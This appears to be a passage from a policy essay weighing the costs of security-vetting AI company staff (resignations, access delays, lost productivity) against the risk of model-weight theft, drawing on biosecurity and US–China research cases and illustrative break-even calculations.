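Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues compared the scientific literature before and after new biosecurity rules. The numbers of papers and authors on anthrax and Ebola both rose. But the number of anthrax papers per $1 million of funding fell from 17 before 2002 to three afterwards, according to Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. For Ebola it fell from 14 to six, while for a bacterium outside the new rules it stayed the same, according to the magazine Discover. Authors also came and went more quickly in the regulated field, but the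 team didn't see this in the comparison field.

Vetting probably explains only a small part of the fall. Funding grew enormously at the same time, and new money often goes into buildings, or into new teams that take years to publish. Laboratories also had to pay for guards, cameras and walls. The scientists complained mostly about paperwork, such as recording the exact volume of a sample each time they moved it between containers.

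The waiting times are more relevant to an AI company. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, told Grant that it took her about a month to get into the highest-security area in 1998. By 2010 newcomers were waiting six to nine months just to enter the level below, because of background checks and medical and psychological tests.

If 15 per cent of a group of 500 leave each year, the company needs 75 replacements. If each waits six months for access, the total wait is about 38 person-years. A one-month wait would reduce that to about six. The longer wait could be a greater loss to the company than the 20 departures, and it recurs every year. Provisional access would avoid much of this loss.

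Researchers who stay may also get less done. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* reports that after the National Institutes of Health began investigating scientists' links with China, those who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for that study said the investigations had harmed their research, and two had lost their funding for several years. An AI researcher who stops asking a former classmate for advice, in case it looks bad, will also work less well, but this won't appear in personnel records.

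### Weighing departures against theft

For a rough comparison, if each departure costs the company $2 million in recruitment and lost work, twenty departures cost about $40 million. If each of the 500 people costs $1 million a year to employ and loses 2 per cent of their time, about a week, to forms and interviews, that adds $10 million. The total for the first year is then $50 million, provided that replacements do other useful work while they wait for access.

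To estimate the benefit, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that one of the 500 steals something very valuable, and that vetting halves that chance. Vetting would then prevent an average of one theft every hundred years. It would pay for itself in the first year if a theft would cost more than $5 billion ($50 million divided by 1 per cent).

All these numbers are invented. The table changes one at a time to show how much each matters.

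| Assumption | Low value | Break-even loss | High value | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra quit rate | 0.5% | $2.5 billion | 10% | $12 billion |
| Cost of each departure | $1 million | $3 billion | $10 million | $21 billion |
| Yearly chance of theft without vetting | 0.2% | $50 billion | 10% | $1 billion |
| Share of thefts that vetting prevents | 10% | $25 billion | 80% | $3 billion |

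The quit rate changes the answer about fivefold over this range, while the chance of theft changes it fiftyfold. The damage from a theft is even less certain. On the original assumptions, vetting 500 people to prevent a loss of over $1 billion, like American Superconductor's, wouldn't pay for itself in the first year. If stolen weights helped a foreign state build weapons, the loss could far exceed any figure in the table. The answer therefore depends mainly on how likely a theft is and how much harm it would do, the two things companies know least about.

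The case for vetting is stronger over a longer period, because most of the resignations would probably come in the first year, while the protection would last as long as the company kept checking. Over five years, with the $10 million of lost time each year, the break-even loss falls to about $1.8 billion.

Vetting fewer people reduces the cost more. If only 150 people can copy the weights and nearly all the risk comes from them, the company can vet just that group and lose about six people instead of 20. The first-year cost then falls to $15 million and the break-even loss to $1.5 billion.

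The company and the country would also weigh the costs and benefits of vetting differently. A researcher who moves from one American laboratory to another costs her old employer $2 million but the country very little. If she moves to Beijing, the country loses too. The harm from a theft, however, might fall mostly on people outside the company. A company that considers only its own profits will therefore tend to vet less than the government would like.

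The calculation also leaves out the expertise that people take with them when they leave. Senator Bill Cassidy reminded the 2025 hearing of a scientist who lost his clearance, returned to China and helped to build its missile programme. He almost certainly meant Qian Xuesen of the California Institute of Technology, whose clearance the US government revoked in 1950. Nobody ever proved that Qian was a spy, but the decision gave China one of the world's best rocket engineers.

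If one in 2,000 of the people who left because of vetting did as much damage as the theft the company feared, 20 departures would add a 1 per cent risk of that much damage, cancelling the first year's benefit. This risk is more worrying for research ideas than for model weights, because people who leave with only what is in their heads can't hand over the weights. Dismissed staff may also need money. Richmond told senators that she had received a letter offering her $40,000 for an hour's work in China, and that other people have mortgages to pay.

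The formula also counts departures that help the company, though, such as a foreign agent quitting to avoid an interview.

### What might persuade people to stay

Help with forms has the most direct support. Of the 445 surveyed scientists who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures, while 66 per cent worried that working with Chinese researchers would put them under suspicion. A company could pay for independent advice and give people a month to correct their answers without penalty. This is cheap, though nobody seems to have tested whether it persuades people to stay. If it cut q from 3 to 1.5 per cent among the 500, it would retain about seven people, worth $15 million on the assumptions above.

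The evidence for guaranteed reassignment is mixed. A Chinese-American scientist at Los Alamos took early retirement and switched from classified to unclassified work, according to a colleague in The Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs*. But after Lee's dismissal, the Energy Department told Feng Gai, a protein expert at Los Alamos, to stay at home while the lab set up a new screening system for foreigners. The University of Pennsylvania then hired him and gave him a $400,000 laboratory, according to another excerpt from Chang's book on the Seton Hall University site. He might have accepted the offer anyway, but having no work to do gave him good reason to consider it.

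Clear notice probably helps, though the evidence comes from cases without it. Some researchers at NIST learned of the three-year limit only when they saw new wording in their agreements. At Los Alamos, a review by former senator Howard Baker and former congressman Lee Hamilton found frequent, inconsistent and politically driven changes to security procedures, according to AIP. The review linked these changes to a widespread lack of personal responsibility for security, so confusing rules may make a laboratory less secure as well as less pleasant to work in. A company should still withdraw unnecessary access before it gives notice.

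Independent appeals mainly reduce f, by correcting mistaken refusals like those of the port workers. It is not known whether a good appeals process also makes other staff less likely to resign, but it seems likely, because people who fear a mistake would know that someone could correct it.

Reassurance from managers may do less than they hope. In the survey, scientists' views of their university's leadership didn't significantly predict whether they wanted to leave. They feared the federal government, and a university president couldn't promise that it would leave them alone. An AI company that runs its own checks can make more useful promises, such as who will see the answers and when it will delete them. If it passes the files to a government agency, it can no longer keep those promises by itself.
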